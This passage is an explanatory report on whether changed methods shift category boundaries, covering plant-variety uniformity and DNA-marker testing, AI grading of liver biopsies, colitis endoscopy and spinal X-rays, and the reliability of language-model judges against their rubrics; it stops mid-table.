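The share of candidates is much higher because the experts assessed each one on about 44 characteristics. Extrapolation is also unusually common in ryegrass. An earlier study put it at 13% of cases for ryegrass but only 1–2% for oilseed rape.

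These figures make the result of the historical comparison less reassuring. Most candidates are uniform enough to pass under any sensible trend line, so few decisions will change even if the two versions give very different results at the edges of the range. The candidates at the edges are the most unusual, so they are probably easy to call distinct, and for some of them whether the breeder gets a right may well depend on the uniformity decision.

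British experts recommend that people decide the difficult cases. UPOV's *Guidance on extrapolation when using Combined Over-Years Uniformity (COYU)* (2026), which they wrote, advises accepting the calculated result up to an index of 1.2 and reviewing it between 1.2 and 1.5. Above 1.5, it advises experts at the test centre to decide without relying on the calculation.

Its worked examples show how hard that can be. An oilseed rape candidate with an index of 1.29 passed because its p-value of 0.0076 was above the 0.003 cut-off. The experts still called it marginal, noting that the extrapolation had made the test less strict. A ryegrass with an index of 2.82 for spring height also formally passed. It lay near the extended trend in all three years, but nobody could know whether the trend continued that far. The guidance also argues for passing it on the grounds that a variety so unlike the others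 has no comparable varieties and should therefore count as uniform. That would in effect exempt the most unusual varieties from the test. British statisticians still have to propose a rule for how unusual a candidate must be before this applies.

### The old and new formulas in 2026

In 2020 UPOV's working party agreed draft guidance that labelled the moving average "superseded". UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2024) attributes part of the later delay to the difficulty of installing the software on secure government computers. In June 2026 the United Kingdom was still running the two versions in parallel, though Vernon and colleagues expected the protocols to change "very soon". The change will apply to new candidates, so breeders with varieties already in trials presumably won't face a different test halfway through.

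France has also compared the two versions. In *Comparison of COY U method*, Philibert and Lafaillette (2026) report trying both on cocksfoot, lucerne, the hybrid grass Festulolium, and forage and turf types of tall fescue. With the same probability levels for each version, no uniformity verdict changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The spline should be more lenient at equal levels, so if no verdict changed, few candidates can have been close to the limit.

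In their comparison of p-values, a moving-average value of 0.001 corresponded to about 0.004 with the spline overall, but to anything from 0.001 to 0.005 depending on the species. Converting 0.001 to 0.003 for every species could therefore tighten the standard slightly for one crop and loosen it for another. France plans to run both versions routinely and set a level for each species.

The other French study, *Comparison of software for COYD, U* (Lafaillette and Philibert, 2026), changed only the program, not the formula. The choice of software would have altered some decisions, and the serious differences were in uniformity. British, French and Chinese programs all applied the moving-average version, at the same probability level, to the same data on 33 tall fescues, nine of them candidates. For the time at which flower heads emerge, the limit was 1.69 in the Chinese program, 1.83 in the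 British and 2.02 in the French.

The Chinese limits were the lowest for all eleven characteristics. Six of the nine candidates were above the Chinese limit for the tendency to form flower heads, but none was above the British or French limit. Lafaillette and Philibert conclude that the British and French programs led to the same decisions, with two candidates rejected. But in their printed figures, one candidate is well over the British limit for emergence time (2.11 against 1.83) and just inside the French one (1.99 against 2.02).

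The trial used an older version of the Chinese software, and the French team intends to test a corrected one. The discrepancy may be an ordinary programming error. Whatever the cause, an office could have announced that it applied COYU at 0.1%, as UPOV describes it, and rejected varieties that another office applying the same stated standard would have accepted. UPOV's working party agreed in June 2026 that it could make its instructions for the calculation clearer.

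### When a DNA marker replaces a field test

Changing COYU did not alter the measurements, but DNA offers a different kind of evidence. A molecular marker is an identifiable stretch of DNA that varies between plants, and a laboratory can read it without growing the plant to maturity. UPOV's *Guidance on the Use of Biochemical and Molecular Markers in the Examination* (2020) accepts two ways of using markers in a DUS test.

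In the first, examiners use a marker as a substitute for one characteristic they already assess. The laboratory must test as many plants as the ordinary method requires, and someone must verify that the marker reliably predicts the characteristic. Markers for different genes count as different ways of examining the same characteristic, so two varieties that tolerate the same weedkiller because of different genes are not distinct in that respect.

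UPOV's tomato example shows how a DNA marker can miss a resistant plant. A tomato can resist one strain of the tomato mosaic virus through the gene Tm1 or through certain forms of another gene, Tm2. Laboratories have a reliable marker for Tm2 but not for Tm1. If a breeder claims resistance and the marker confirms it, the office can accept the result without infecting any plants. If the marker does not confirm the claim, or if the breeder says the variety is susceptible, the office must run the traditional test. Without that test, the office would record a tomato whose resistance comes only from Tm1 as susceptible, and might then find it distinct from another resistant tomato that looks identical.

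Euroseeds' *DNA-Based markers* (2019), a position paper from the European seed industry, supports predicting characteristics from DNA markers only where the prediction is fully reliable. According to Wallace's *United Kingdom research and development to support DUS examination*, the United Kingdom was not yet using markers to examine any characteristic in October 2025.

### Calibrating genetic distance in maize

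The second accepted use is deciding which known varieties an office needs to grow beside a candidate. French examiners had about 3,000 maize parent lines in their collection and 350 new ones to test, which made over a million possible pairs. They already scored visible differences with the GAIA program and wanted to know whether genetic distance could safely rule out more pairs.

To find out, they grew 504 pairs of lines side by side and had a panel of maize experts rate each pair. A rating of 1 meant the two lines were similar or very close, 3 meant they were distinct but close, and 5 meant they were clearly distinct. Ratings of 7 and 9 meant the lines were so different that comparing them side by side was unnecessary. To be cautious, the examiners kept the lowest rating the panel gave each pair. They then used 60 markers to calculate the genetic distance between the lines in each pair.

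No pair with a genetic distance above 0.15 received a rating of 1. The examiners added a safety margin and set the threshold at 0.2, which they combined with the GAIA score:

| Visible distance (GAIA points) | Genetic distance | Grow the pair side by side? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Any | Yes |
| 2 to below 6 | Below 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 to below 6 | 0.2 or more | No |
| 6 or more | Any | No |

When the answer is no, the office treats the two lines as distinct without comparing them directly. DNA alone cannot make a pair distinct under this scheme, because the lines must still differ visibly by at least 2 points. But if the lines are genetically distant, the office can skip the field comparison at 2 points of visible difference instead of 6.

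The calibration supports this fairly well, though 504 pairs cannot rule out rare exceptions. If 300 of them were more than 0.15 apart, for instance, finding no lookalikes among them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The safety margin and the 2-point minimum are meant to catch such cases. The threshold also applies only to one crop and one set of markers. An office that switched markers would get different distances and need to recheck the 0.2 threshold.

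Argentina has used this model for soybean since 2019. UPOV noted in June 2026 that the Argentine work had considered more than 800 varieties, including most of the known varieties that farmers could grow there. Argentina has regulated how its office chooses markers, interprets the data and maintains the marker set. Even so, when a commercial supplier stopped selling the public marker set that the office relied on, the office had to find other ways to keep using the model.

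British researchers are trying a variation with barley, using machine learning to predict varieties' visible characteristics from their DNA. They have DNA data for about 70% of the varieties in the national collection. Wallace reports that the predictions select 50% more varieties for field comparison than observed characteristics do, with good overlap between the two selections. The extra plots cost money, but the predictions are available before the first season and might save a year of testing. "Good overlap" doesn't show how many necessary varieties the predictions miss. The team plans to run the method alongside real applications from three successive years before relying on it.

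### Should DNA alone make a variety distinct?

Some researchers would go further and judge distinctness directly from DNA. UPOV has not positively assessed the use of DNA markers as characteristics in their own right.

Wallace's 2023 article gives two reasons against testing varieties by DNA alone. First, part of a plant's genome is non-coding, and differences there may not affect any trait. If those differences counted, a breeder could quite easily register a new variety that offers growers no improvement. Second, two varieties that look different can have the same DNA profile, and the test would treat them as one variety. Wallace concludes that a wholly DNA-based test is not appropriate "yet".

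Yang, Russell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Overcoming barriers to the registration of new plant varieties under the DUS* that visible traits are a worse basis for registration than their defenders admit. They studied 805 British barley varieties and the 28 characteristics examiners use for the crop. For 395 varieties, they could compare notes from two official test centres, one in England and one in Scotland. On average, the centres gave the same note for only two-thirds of the characteristics, and only three varieties had no mismatches.

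They also estimated heritability, roughly the share of a trait's variation that comes from genes rather than soil, weather or the examiner. It was below 0.5 for 15 of the 28 characteristics, and only 0.10 for ear shape. Some of the most heritable characteristics are of little use for telling varieties apart. The number of grain rows, for example, had a heritability of 1.00, but British breeders overwhelmingly prefer two-rowed barley.

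Breeding for yield also makes varieties harder to tell apart, because high-yielding barleys tend to be short with erect ears. Yang and colleagues found that varieties had become more alike in their official characteristics over time, especially in spring barley. A breeder can therefore produce a better variety and still struggle to find the visible difference needed to register it.

Their harshest conclusion, that the system simply judges varieties by random effects of the environment, is overstated, because the centres' notes differed by only about half a point on average. When a decision is close, examiners also grow the two varieties in the same field in the same season, which removes much of the variation between places and years. The mismatches matter more where an office relies on written descriptions from elsewhere to decide which varieties to leave out of the trial.

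Yang and colleagues instead want "genomic DUS", based on many markers. Researchers had already suggested sets of 3,072 markers for maize and 6,000 for soybean, but one set proposed for barley had only 39. Yang and colleagues simulated offspring of known parents and found that, under the barley set, 88.4% had more than a 1% chance of matching another. They estimate that an office would need at least 500 to 1,000 markers to separate varieties properly.

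Using that many markers would partly address Wallace's concern about different varieties with identical profiles. But it makes the other concern more pressing, because almost any two separately bred lines will differ at at least one of a thousand markers. An office would have to decide how large a genetic difference counts as clear. If it calibrated the threshold against examiners, as France did for maize, it would build in the judgements that Yang and colleagues distrust. Otherwise it would be choosing a new minimum distance between varieties, and the breeders who already disagree about that distance would have to argue about it again in genetic units. A strict threshold could also exclude a variety with one valuable new trait if the trait comes from a single gene and the rest of the variety's DNA matches an older one.

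Roberts, Neugebauer and colleagues propose a compromise in *Integrating genomic prediction into crop DUS testing*. They would keep visible characteristics as the legal basis, but combine field measurements with genetic predictions of the same characteristics to better estimate each variety's true average. They found that this could significantly improve decisions on distinctness in perennial ryegrass. The method avoids the problem of non-coding differences because it uses DNA only to predict visible characteristics. However, it could still lower the standard for distinctness, as a better camera could.

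## Does software keep the category boundaries that clinicians used?

Many clinical scores, like the notes that plant examiners record, divide a continuous scale into a few numbered grades. Scar tissue builds up gradually in a diseased liver, but a pathologist reports it as one of five stages. Neighbouring stages usually have no natural gap between them, so many patients fall close to a boundary.

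Which side of a category boundary a patient falls on can affect what they are told or which treatment they can get. Mammography clinics in the United States must tell each woman whether her breast tissue is dense, which in practice means it is in the upper two of four density categories. From 2021 to 2023, the American approval of the drug abemaciclib for early breast cancer required at least 20% of the tumour's cells to show Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells. If a pathologist had counted 19% and a program had measured 21%, the program's result would have made the patient eligible.

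Clinical trials use grades twice, once to decide who can enter and again to decide who has improved. Suppose a program scores scarring on a continuous scale and reports stage 2 from 2.0 upwards. If a new version scores everything 0.1 higher, everyone who used to score between 1.9 and 2.0 now qualifies for a trial that requires stage 2. The new version also changes who counts as improved. A patient whose score fell from 2.15 to 1.95 used to drop a stage, but now goes from 2.25 to 2.05 and stays in stage 2. Another patient, who went from 1.95 to 1.75 without changing stage, now goes from 2.05 to 1.85 and counts as improved. The number of improved patients might stay the same even though they are different people.

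### How AIM-NASH learned to grade livers

AIM-NASH, a program from the company PathAI, grades biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat, inflammation and cell damage in the liver can lead to cirrhosis. Pathologists normally give each biopsy four scores: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, "ballooning" (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4. The first three add up to an activity score.

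Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, at least 1 point in each component, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. They count the disease as resolved if ballooning is 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1. According to *A data-driven approach to decode metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, people often treat an activity score of 4 or more as a diagnosis. The score's designers explicitly rejected this use.

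*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) describes how PathAI trained the program. Fifty-nine pathologists marked more than 100,000 examples of fat, scar tissue and other features on digitized slides, and neural networks learned from these to label the features across a whole slide. PathAI then used grades from eight pathologists to train another network to turn the pattern of labels into grades.

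Some pathologists consistently grade higher than others. During training, the model estimated an adjustment for each one's tendency to grade high or low, but it left these adjustments out when grading new slides. Its boundaries are therefore roughly those of the group. This is sensible, but the boundaries will move if a trial switches from one strict pathologist to the model.

The program calculates a continuous score, then cuts it into grades at points it learned in training. Given the same image ten times, it returned the same grades every time. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) found that it was less consistent when laboratories scanned the same glass slide again. Grades from scans on different days agreed 93–96% of the time, depending on the feature, and grades from scans at three different laboratories agreed 85–91% of the time.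 All the scanners were the same model. These rates are still a large improvement on those for pairs of pathologists working without the program, who agreed on only 45–70% of grades.

### Comparing the program with pathologists

Pulaski and colleagues tested the program on 1,481 biopsies from completed trials. Panels of two liver pathologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. Other pathologists graded the biopsies on their own, and another group graded them with the program's help. The researchers compared both sets of grades with the panels' using a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two grades more heavily than a disagreement of one.

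| Feature | Pathologist alone vs panel | Pathologist with AIM-NASH vs panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The program had to be no more than 0.1 worse than unaided pathologists. It met this standard on all four features and was clearly better on inflammation and ballooning. A second panel of unaided pathologists was a harder comparison, since it agreed with the first panel on fibrosis with a kappa of 0.72, while assisted pathologists reached 0.65. PathAI and several drug companies paid for the study, and many of its authors worked for them.

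These figures don't show whether the categories stayed the same size. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which accepted the program as an aid to pathologists in trials, gives more detail. Of the biopsies that the panel had placed in stages 2 and 3, readings with AIM-NASH put 9.3 percentage points more in that category than unaided pathologists did. Of the remaining biopsies, they put 8.6 points more in it. About nine more biopsies in every hundred therefore end up in stages 2 and 3, whatever the mix of patients.

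Kappa for this category still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.57. As in the example of the thousand cases, agreement improved as the category grew. The extra patients may be a correction, since the comparison is with individual pathologists. If they were missing patients whom the panel placed in stages 2 and 3, the program's count may be closer to the panel's.

The result was weaker at the boundary between stages 1 and 2, where most trials start to admit patients. Kappa there was 0.50 with the program and 0.54 without it. The program missed its target because the margin of error included a loss of more than 0.1. It was also worse than unaided pathologists at recognizing stage 1 and ruling out stage 3, which would fit a tendency to assign higher stages. The agency thought it debatable whether this was a real property of the program or due to chance.

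Specialists did not always agree on the old boundary either. In another part of the validation, three liver specialists checked the same 160 small areas of tissue for ballooned cells. One found them in 44% of the areas, another in 58% and the third in 69%. Because MASH counts as resolved only when ballooning is 0, whether a patient's disease counted as resolved could depend on which specialist read the slide. Iyer and colleagues also cite a trial in which a second pathologist found that a substantial share of the patients did not meet the entry criteria.

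### What the program changes in trial results

PathAI and its partners have used the program to rescore several completed trials without a pathologist checking the grades. In the ATLAS trial, which tested drug combinations for advanced scarring, the program classified more patients as responders to one combination than the trial's pathologist did. In an early trial of resmetirom, which later became the first approved drug for MASH, the program classified fewer patients as responders than the pathologist did on one measure and about the same number on another.

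| Share of treated patients who responded | AIM-NASH | Trial's pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: less fibrosis, MASH no worse | 27% | 19% |
| ATLAS: MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | 24% | 5% |
| ATLAS: activity score down 2 or more | 60% | 35% |
| Resmetirom: activity score down 2 or more | 41% | 56% |
| Resmetirom: MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | 26% | 25% |

A higher response rate doesn't necessarily make a drug look better, because the program scores the placebo group too. For the activity score in ATLAS, the program found more responders than the pathologist did in both the drug and placebo groups. The odds of responding were 5.1 times higher on the drugs than on placebo according to the program, and 5.7 times higher according to the pathologist. For resolved MASH, neither method found a statistically significant difference from placebo, despite the large gap between 24% and 5%.

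A second pathologist in the resmetirom trial put the response on the activity score at 42%, almost exactly the program's figure and 14 points from the first pathologist's. The program would therefore seem to change the result only if it replaced the first pathologist. All three readings favoured the drug over placebo.

The conclusion changed in a trial of pegbelfermin, where the difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant when the program scored the biopsies but not when the pathologist did. In a trial of semaglutide, the program's scores showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, partly because the lower doses looked less effective than they had under a pathologist's scoring. In the large phase 3 trial of resmetirom, using the program lowered response rates somewhat in both the drug and placebo groups but did not change the conclusions.

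The European Medicines Agency saw no sign that the program systematically biased trial results, because the rates had moved in both directions. That is a reasonable conclusion about drug effects, but the mixed results are weaker evidence that the boundary stayed the same. The trials had different pathologists, and a program with a fixed boundary would raise the response rate where it replaced a strict pathologist and lower it where it replaced a lenient one. We would therefore expect mixed results if the boundary had moved in many of the trials, by an amount that depended on the pathologist. If companies all adopt the program, their new trials will be easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with the old ones.

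Part of the drop in placebo responses may reflect more accurate scoring. Trials admit patients whose first biopsy scores above a threshold, and some qualify only because the pathologist happened to score that biopsy too high. Their next score tends to be lower even if the liver hasn't changed, so they count as improved. If the program rescores both biopsies, this false improvement should largely disappear, because the program's errors didn't affect which patients were admitted.

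Iyer and colleagues also found some evidence that the continuous score captures something that matters to patients. Among patients with stage 3 fibrosis, it predicted who would progress to cirrhosis modestly better than the program's whole-number stages did (0.66 versus 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But they say nobody yet knows how large a change in the continuous score is clinically meaningful.

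### Two models and a specialist for colitis

Doctors usually grade the endoscopic appearance of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the large bowel, with the Mayo Endoscopic Score, which runs from 0 for inactive disease or a normal bowel to 3 for severe disease. *Kinetics of intestinal ultrasound and shear-wave elastography to assess early response*, a study of patients taking the drug filgotinib, uses the common cut-offs of 0 for remission and 0 or 1 for improvement. The second cut-off is awkward because it depends on telling the mildly fragile bowel lining of grade 1 from the moderately fragile lining of grade 2, which readers do inconsistently, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Inflammatory Bowel Disease Endoscopy*.

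Trials often have two specialists score each video and a third settle disagreements. In a 2025 study in *BMJ Open Gastroenterology*, Gottlieb and colleagues instead had two separately trained models score 150 full-length videos, with a gastroenterologist deciding only when the models disagreed. According to EMJ's *Hybrid AI-Human Scoring System Matches Expert Readers in Ulcerative Colitis Trials*, the weighted kappa against the reference standard was 0.78, enough to pass the non-inferiority test, and the number of human readings fell by 81%.

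The old method needs two or three human readings per video, or 300 to 450 in all. A cut of 81% leaves between 57 and 85 readings, so a specialist saw between 38% and 57% of the videos. For the rest, two models gave the same grade and nobody checked it. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. But if both were trained on grades from readers who were lenient about grade 1, they will give the same lenient grade and the specialist will never see the video.

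The new method agreed with the reference standard about improvement in 82.7% of the videos and about remission in 89.3%. The two disagreed about improvement in about 26 videos. If the new method found improvement where the reference standard didn't as often as the reverse, the share of patients rated as improved stayed the same. But if all 26 disagreements were in the same direction, that share changed by 17 percentage points, which would be enough to alter a trial's result.

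Human readers were not consistent here either. The final score of 16% of the videos depended on which readers happened to rate them. A method that reduces this element of chance has an advantage, even if its boundary is slightly different.

Other studies of colitis software report measures that don't depend on a boundary. Stidham, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Model vs Human Reviewers*, found that their model separated moderate or severe disease from remission with an "area under the curve" of 0.97. This means that, given one random patient from each group, the model scores the sicker one higher 97% of the time. The model ranks patients well, but it could label a third of them as sick or two-thirds, depending on the cutoff.

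Software can also change what a label covers. *Automated AI-based Mayo Endoscopic Scoring for ulcerative colitis* describes a model trained on images from Turkey and tested on adults in China and children in the United States. Its agreement with experts on the four grades (0.81–0.85) was close to the experts' agreement with one another (0.88). But the version that detects "remission" includes grade 1 as well as grade 0. If a trial that defines remission as grade 0 alone used this version, it would count patients with mild disease as in remission.

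### When 5% fat is no longer 5%

A program can apply a written cut-off exactly and still move the boundary if it measures a different quantity. On the standard scale for liver biopsies, less than 5% fat is grade 0 and 5–33% is grade 1. Doctors also commonly use 5% as the minimum for diagnosing fatty liver. Pathologists estimate how much of the tissue is affected, roughly the share of liver cells that contain fat droplets, whereas image software usually adds up the area of the droplets.

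The two percentages differ widely. *Real-World Insights in Designing SteatoStat*, which presents software for measuring liver fat, describes an earlier study that calculated fat from pixel colour. Grade 1 biopsies had a median of 2.6% fat, and the middle half of the results ranged from 1.7% to 3.8%. Applying the 5% rule to these results would move at least three-quarters of the grade 1 biopsies to grade 0. Most of the grade 1 patients would lose their diagnosis, although neither their livers nor the 5% threshold had changed.

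The pixel count may well be the better measurement, since it is more precise and repeatable than an estimate by eye, but it needs its own cut-off. AIM-NASH, for example, learns its cut-offs from pathologists' grades instead of taking the percentages in the written scale literally.

### Putting bad models into two trials

All of these programs were reasonably good. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues at the drug company Novartis wanted to know what would happen to a trial if the program was terrible. They used two completed trials of secukinumab, the company's drug for inflammatory disease of the spine. Radiologists had graded 24 corners of the vertebrae on each patient's X-rays from 0 to 3 and added up the grades, for a total between 0 and 72.

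The researchers compared the usual pair of human readers with two ways of using AI. As an "independent reader", the AI replaced the second human and its score counted towards the result. As a "supporting reader", the AI checked the first human's score, but its own score never counted. The first human's score stood unless the AI disagreed, in which case a second human read the X-rays.

They tried each arrangement with a model of moderate quality, a model that gave random grades and a model that gave every corner a 0. With the moderate model, the average total in the first trial was about 10 under all three arrangements. With the random model as an independent reader, the average rose to 18.9, because random grades add up to 36 on average and the result included part of that. The all-zero model distorted the results surprisingly little, because about 80% of the corners really were 0.

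Even the random model did little harm to the estimates when used as a supporting reader. It disagreed with the first human so often that the trial went back to using two humans and saved no money. With the moderate model, only 60% of patients needed a second human reader, and the share needing arbitration fell from 49% to 39%.

The second trial had patients with much milder disease, more than 90% of whom scored 0, and the researchers reused the model they had trained on the first trial. As an independent reader, the model gave an average starting score about 50% higher than the human readers did (1.18 against 0.78 in the treated group). Its scores also showed the control group improving slightly, while the human readers' scores showed it getting slightly worse. In the first trial, its independent scores had been close to the human average. When it was used as a supporting reader, the results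 were close to the human ones in both trials.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI should work as a supporting reader in trials, and their results favour that. The results are weaker evidence that using AI this way preserves a trial's findings. The original trials had found no significant difference in spinal damage between the drug and control groups, and every arrangement of readers reproduced that, but a method that blurred a real effect could also have found no difference.

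A supporting reader can also influence the result without contributing a score, because it determines which readings get a second look. Suppose the first radiologist misses early damage and grades a spine 0. The all-zero model gives the same grade, so the mistake stands. If the radiologist sees the damage, the grades differ and a second reader can overrule the finding. Over many patients, this could lower scores. The effect must have been small here, since the average was 9.8 with the moderate model and 10.0 with two humans, but it could matter more where the first reader often misses damage.

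### When clinicians see the score first

The spinal study used readings that radiologists had made without seeing any AI score. In practice, a clinician often sees the program's answer first, which can change the clinician's own reading.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in December 2023. They showed hospital clinicians in 13 American states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, about 76% with predictions from a standard model, and 62% with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

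Showing clinicians image-based explanations of the biased model's predictions, which might have revealed the error, raised their accuracy only to 64%, and that increase could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some kinds of patients, so training might help. The participants judged written cases in a survey, without seeing a patient or being able to ask a colleague, so they may have relied on the model more or less than they would on a ward.

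The AIM-NASH validation provides newer evidence from specialists doing something closer to their real work. Pathologists who graded the same slides with the program's help agreed almost perfectly. Pairwise kappa for ballooning was 0.97 to 1 with the program, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 without it, and kappa for inflammation was exactly 1 with the program.

Most of this agreement comes from the rules of the test. Pathologists could record any disagreement with the program, but they could change a grade only if they differed from it by at least two points, and a second pathologist then had to review the change. Pulaski and colleagues explain that the rule was meant to limit individual bias. Every category boundary lies between two neighbouring grades, so the rule also left nearly every boundary to the program. If the program reported no ballooning and the inflammation score was low enough, the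 patient counted as recovered even if the pathologist saw slight ballooning (grade 1). Pathologists also could not move a patient from stage 2 fibrosis to stage 1, or out of a trial.

This is the reverse of the supporting reader in the spinal study, where the human score was kept and the AI could only request another human reader. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but in the AIM-NASH test the human was there mainly to catch gross errors. The program's grades alone agreed with the panel almost exactly as well as the assisted grades did.

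The pathologists also seem to have moved towards the program's grades of their own accord. They recorded a one-grade disagreement with it in 15–22% of cases and a larger one in fewer than 2%, so they accepted its grade at least three-quarters of the time. The panel, which had not seen the program's grades, matched the assisted fibrosis stage in only 63.5% of cases. Some of the gap could have other causes, because the panel consisted of different people and a pathologist might not bother to record a small disagreement that can't change anything. Having the same pathologists grade the same slides with and without the program, several weeks apart, could separate these explanations.

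Once clinicians have worked this way for a few years, their grades are no longer an independent check on the program. If a company trains a new version on assisted grades, or tests it against them, the new version will score well for reproducing the old one's boundary, including any mistakes in it. This will be recorded as agreement with expert pathologists. The panel in the AIM-NASH study avoided the problem by grading without the program, but that becomes more expensive to arrange as hospitals and trials come to rely on needing fewer human readings.

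## Does a language model judge apply the standard in its rubric?

The pathologists who worked with AIM-NASH looked at every slide, but when a company or research group tests a chatbot, a language model often grades all the answers and nobody reads most of them. The company or group states its standard in the rubric, so the grades reflect that standard only if the model's verdicts follow the rubric.

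### From a prompt to a leaderboard

A researcher sends the judge a prompt containing a user's question, an answer to grade and usually a rubric. The judge returns a score, say from 1 to 10, or a pass/fail grade. In the pairwise format, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie.

A benchmark then combines the verdicts into a score. AlpacaEval, one of the most widely used, has 805 questions. For each question, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, a version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, so 483 wins give 60%. Other benchmarks give each model a rating, as in chess. In the usual formula, a model with rating a beats a model with rating b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

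Language model judges replaced human graders mainly because they are cheap and fast. Developers may try dozens of versions of a model, and they can't recruit people to grade each one. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, which trains models on comparisons between answers, reported only results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a language model. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,171 papers on text generation and found that in 2025, language model judges appeared in more papers than human evaluation did.

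Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that it ranks systems as people do. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. AlpacaEval's developers reported a correlation of 0.98 between their ranking and Chatbot Arena's. Other researchers report how often a judge picks the same answer as a person. Both methods use human verdicts as the reference standard, and neither checks whether the judge followed its rubric.

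### Criteria that change during grading

The rubric may also be flawed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) ran into this problem when they built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for their own AI applications. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some in ordinary code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

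On a set of AI-written product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from an earlier, fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two tools did equally well.

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on a system that picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

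A change like that can greatly change the pass rate. Suppose every output lists three entities and each has a 90% chance of being a proper noun. If all three must be proper nouns, 73% of outputs pass. If two are enough, 97% pass. A judge that applies the first version would still fail outputs that the rubric's author now considers good.

If people fix a rubric before they have graded many outputs, they might therefore not agree with its standard a week later. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the criteria changed in response to the system's outputs, and a new system will produce different ones. They compare this to a court refining a legal standard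 as new cases arrive.

More grading wouldn't have fixed every mismatch. All nine participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One took this to mean that the system should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's standard.

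### Do the verdicts follow the criteria?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges' overall verdicts followed from their own verdicts on each criterion. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, with a rubric that listed correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a verdict on every criterion and then an overall one. The researchers fitted this equation, along with a more flexible version:

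overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + error

If a judge combines the criteria consistently, the error should be small. But it accounted for 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71–90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the settings. Some of this error may come from legitimate changes in weighting. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand, and any change in weights shows up as error in an equation with fixed weights.

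The overlap between criteria is harder to excuse. Scores on most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so the five worked almost like one. Conciseness was the exception, but it had little influence on the judges' overall verdicts. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but with correlations this high, carefully rewriting one criterion might have little effect.

Asking the judge about the criteria one at a time instead of all together changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the models. That is fine for a team that only wants a ranking. But if a company releases a model once its average score reaches 4 out of 5, the prompt format could determine whether the model passes.

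These problems don't show in the final leaderboard. Once the benchmark had converted the verdicts into ratings, the criteria seemed to explain over 99% of the differences between them, though averaging over hundreds of questions probably accounts for part of that figure.

Another way to test a judge is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to scientific claims, using the standard that a claim should not go beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin". Replacing "this basin" with "all basins" widens its scope, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Either edit turns the sentence into an overclaim, while reordering its clauses or changing its formatting does not.

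The researchers defined two measures:

- S, or invariance, is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- R, or sensitivity, is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge needs a high S and a high R. One that gives every claim the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Most earlier tests of judges measured only invariance (S), so a judge that ignored the claims could have passed them.

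Three people decided independently whether each edit made the claim go further, without knowing which version was the original. This left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones. Seven models then gave graded scores, and the researchers set each model's cut-off so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
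|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
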